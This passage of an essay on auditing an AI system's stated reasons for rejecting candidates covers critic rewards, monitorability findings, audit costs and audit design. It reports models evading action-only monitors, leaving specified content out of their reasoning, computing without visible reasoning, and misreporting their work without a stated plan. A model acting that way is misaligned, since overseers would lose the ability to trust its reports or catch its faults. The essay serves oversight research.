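If the original page scores 0.60 and three rewrites score 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, H is 0.10. The critic's reward is D alone for the first 15 training updates, and then H plus a multiple of D. Meng and colleagues keep D in the second stage so that the critic can't get its whole reward from improvements that followed a wrong diagnosis.

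H resembles a repair test but lacks the comparison with an irrelevant edit. A refiner might improve the page whatever the critic wrote, so a positive H for one criticism does not show that the criticism caused the improvement. This is less of a problem during training than it seems, because the method compares several criticisms of the same page, and any improvement that all of them would have produced cancels out.

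Training all three parts together raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, by 11.3 points to 41.5 on the WebRise benchmark and by 15.4 points to 38.9% on WebGen-Bench. Meng and colleagues report that an extra round of rewriting alone does not explain these gains.

Test results provide ground truth only for what the tests cover. In the sorting example, C passed every test, so a critic trained this way would have lost reward for predicting that C would fail. Yet "fragile" was true, and it was the most useful word in the log. A developer who rewards criticism for agreeing with the tests may train away the complaints that reveal gaps in them. One remedy is to ask the critic for a new test with each complaint. Anybody can check the claim "C crashes on an ordered list of 100,000 numbers" by running C on such a list, and the developer could reward the critic if C crashes, even if the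 original tests didn't cover that case.

A reason that passes such a test is true, but not necessarily faithful to why the system rejected the candidate. The overseer can therefore use these reasons to find faults in rejected candidates, but not in how the system chooses.

### How much reasoning still appears in the text?

Much of the value of decision-time reasons depends on models continuing to write down what they consider. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring written reasoning promising but imperfect, and warned that the ability to do it may be fragile. They recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

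The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence (*Technical primer*, 2026). By December 2026, AISI had evidence that many of the properties that support monitorability were weakening in the frontier models it tests before release, some of them faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

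One of these properties is that hard problems force a model to write out its working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was an estimated 6 minutes. This ability may keep growing as models improve.

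A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning can presumably compare two short programs the same way. Most rejections in this kind of search are small decisions, so the model may do a good deal of computation that a missing or one-word reason doesn't show. Written reasons will probably remain most informative for rejections that take long chains of work, such as abandoning a proof strategy after pages of failed attempts.

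AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models do this in ordinary use. In a separate simulation, recent models more often went undetected by a monitor that saw only their actions. This is a reason for overseers to keep reading the reasoning alongside the actions, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace monitoring the reasoning.

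An overseer of searches should therefore rely more on the candidate, the scores and the inputs to the choice. These parts of the record don't depend on the model's writing, so they are just as useful if the model stops explaining itself.

### What the checking costs

Storage is usually the smallest expense. If each of 10,000 rejections comes with a prompt of 50,000 tokens, the text takes up about 2 gigabytes. Copies of the working files, at one gigabyte per candidate, would take up 10 terabytes, though saving only the changes between versions would take far less.

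A person might need ten minutes to compare a reason with its candidate, or 50 hours for a sample of 300. Language models can check the sample first, and the overseer can then review whatever they flag. This saves a lot of reading, but the overseer then relies on another judge whose own reasons may not be faithful.

A less visible problem is that a plausible reason can persuade an overseer not to look further. An overseer who reads "fails on large inputs" may move on without rerunning the test, which they might have done if the log gave no reason. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models that misreport their work often show no plan to do so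 beforehand. A typical line of reasoning before a misleading report was "Let me summarize what I've done." It is unclear how far such reports are deliberate, but a monitor that looked only for stated bad intentions would miss them either way.

An overseer can keep the stated reason from influencing what they look for by testing the rejected candidate before reading the reason. If the candidate is a program, the overseer can run it on new inputs, write down any faults, and then check whether the log mentions the same ones. This takes longer for each rejection, so the overseer will review fewer of them.

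Audits also influence the reasons a system gives, even if it is never trained on them. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts for a judge and keeps the one whose reasons draw the fewest objections from auditors. If some prompts merely produce more polished writing, the developer will tend to choose one of those, even if nobody intends to mislead anyone.

Auditors can guard against reasons that read well but don't reflect how the system chooses by testing its decisions directly. They could take a sample of rejections that the developer has not seen, repair the stated defects, swap the order of the candidates, and count how often the decisions change. To do well on this audit, a developer would have to change how the system chooses. This works only until the developer starts tuning the system on the same tests, so the auditors would need to vary the edits between audits.
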